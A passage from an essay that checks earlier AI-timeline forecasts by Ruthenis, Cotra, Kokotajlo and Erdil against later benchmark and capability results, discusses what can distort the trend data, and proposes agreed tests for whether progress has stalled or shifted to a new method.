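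Newman had also expected useful agents to need new breakthroughs. Wiblin knows of no progress on learning during deployment before Opus 4.5, and no better explanation for that model's success than more data, more compute and reinforcement learning. So the lack of a visible breakthrough is weaker evidence for the slow path than it seemed.

Even the slow scenario allowed for AI doubling the speed of researchers' work. METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic is a similar figure but a stronger claim, because it refers to the pace of capability gains rather than staff productivity.

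### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis made a more pessimistic forecast in March 2025. *A Bear Case* holds that no known method will lead to AGI and that someone will find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. Ruthenis expected each GPT model from GPT-5 through GPT-6 to bring a smaller improvement than the one before. On Epoch AI's index, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about 12 points, the same as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about 18 times GPT-5's.

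However, Ruthenis was predicting the effect of much larger pretraining runs, and OpenAI's version numbers do not reflect the size of those runs. The forecast held up better on pretraining loss, where GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, until the loss fell sharply in 2026. Ruthenis also dismissed future gains as "meaningless benchmark jumps", so no benchmark score could have refuted the forecast.

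The bear case's predictions about mathematics held up less well. Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2025. That was too early for the test's hardest tier, which Epoch AI added later and declared saturated in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). But Ruthenis did not expect longer reasoning to solve mathematics, and thought reports of AI innovations would prove misleading or cherry-picked. Proof checkers have since confirmed AI solutions to open problems, including some of the most famous.

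Ruthenis had allowed for this, writing that if mathematics were solved, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions". The essay doesn't define what would count as solving mathematics, so its defenders can still argue that the exception doesn't apply.

The central claim, that reinforcement learning will not generalise far beyond work that is easy to check, is still undecided. Ruthenis also expected rival views to lose nearly all their credibility by the end of 2025. But opinion moved the other way that December, when new coding agents impressed many programmers.

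### What three forecasters said in 2023

In 2023, Habryka hosted *AI Timelines*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about when AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40 (2063).

Kokotajlo proposed a six-stage scenario, and he, Cotra and Erdil each gave the probability of AGI by 2027 if events reached each stage. In the fourth stage, due in the third quarter of 2025, an agent keeps learning from its customers' tasks and roughly doubles the productivity of AI researchers. Reaching that stage would have raised Kokotajlo's probability from 50 to 90 percent, Cotra's from 20 to 75 and Erdil's from 6 to 30. Their odds would have risen by factors of 9, 12 and about 7. The three therefore interpreted the evidence similarly, and most of their disagreement came from their different starting probabilities.

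In the fifth stage, in early 2026, AI did essentially all the research at a leading company. This would have raised Erdil's probability from 30 to 95 percent, a likelihood ratio of 44, the largest in the debate. But the description was ambiguous about whether the AI could also run the company. Erdil assumed it could, and said the update might be close to zero if it could do only the research.

Progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. The agent that was supposed to cause a second ChatGPT moment in late 2024 arrived for programmers about a year late. Models still do not continually update their parameters from customers' tasks, and superintelligence did not arrive in the third quarter of 2026. Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment, set about a year earlier than his median forecast.

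Erdil's median scenario was much too slow on its measurable milestones. In it, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, but this took less than two years. Individual AI companies would reach revenue of $30 billion a year in about ten years, but Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion by May 2026, after two and a half years. By then, Erdil had shortened the 40-year median only to 30 years, because progress on agency and on staying coherent through long tasks seemed roughly on trend.

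An AI that could quickly master an unfamiliar kind of task would have moved Erdil towards Cotra's dates and Cotra towards Kokotajlo's. Cotra's example was a system that had trained on other types of video game and became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour. No public result clearly meets that standard. Fable 5 has finished a Pokémon game, but its training data probably contained plenty of advice about Pokémon.

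Cotra's stricter test for 2026 is whether an agent with no training on the new game *Slay the Spire 2* can win as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's August review of ten such predictions, counts it as unmet. Even with software built for the game, agents won six of ten runs at the easiest setting and none of the 21 runs two levels higher.

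AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts, but AI was still far from being able to organise a 100-guest wedding. Overall, milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. Cotra warns that easily specified tasks, as most of these were, are also easier for AI.

The debate also showed that people can disagree about how strongly the same event favors one view over another. Cotra had expected agents that could book flights and restaurants by 2024, and took their absence as some evidence for later dates. Kokotajlo did not draw that conclusion, because he had never expected useful personal assistants to appear long before superintelligence.

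### What could blur the results

Saturated tests, including METR's task set, can make steady progress look like a slowdown. When a model reaches the limit of METR's tasks, evaluators should report its time horizon as a minimum and leave it out of any trend fit that treats it as exact.

Progress in unreleased models stays hidden for a while and can then look sudden. METR also measures some public models late and skips others. Dating each model by the end of its pretraining would help, as would outside tests of internal models, but company secrecy limits such tests. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's report to remove information that could speed up other developers.

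Training schedules can also make a single jump look like a lasting acceleration. Wiblin attributes the jump at Mythos to the model's size and expects another every year or two, each time a company pretrains a new largest model. A lasting acceleration would show up as faster progress between those jumps.

Deliberate slowing has already begun, and it looks like flattening when results are plotted against time. Plotting them against compute removes most of the effect, if companies disclose how much compute they used. A limit on pretraining loss would be harder to correct for, because it would also change what developers choose to improve.

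### Settling the dispute over methods in advance

For Ge and colleagues, the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive. If one does, people who expect steady progress will say that the trend continued, and people who expect flattening will say that the old method had stopped producing gains.

A similar argument followed *A Bear Case*. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that prediction error did not suddenly drop when the Transformer arrived, although it may have begun to fall faster. Ruthenis replied that performance can improve smoothly while the underlying technology changes completely, as when cars replaced horses. Both can be right, so forecasters should agree on two separate tests:

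1. **Pace.** AI progress has stalled if the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by less than 5 points in any 18 months between January 2027 and December 2030. Models that outsiders test before release count, and months in which a leading company has paused training do not.
2. **Method.** Language-model scaling has ended as the main source of progress if the best model depends on something other than next-token pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on scored attempts, longer reasoning, or tools and notes outside the model. It depends on a new method if a version built without it, using the same training and inference compute, achieves less than half of the gain over the best model of December 2026.

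The 5-point threshold is about half of what models without long reasoning gained in 18 months. A stall would favour the flattening view, whatever method developers were using. If progress continued with a new method, the steady-advance view would be right about the pace and the flattening view would be right about the limits of the current method. Letting a model's parameters keep updating while it works would count as a new method. Only developers can build a version of the model without the new method, so they would have to let outsiders check the comparison.

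If these tests had been applied to 2024, with long reasoning left off the list of old methods, they would have shown a new method and no stall. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.5, which relied on a larger pretraining run without long reasoning, gained just under half as much over GPT-4o as o3 did.
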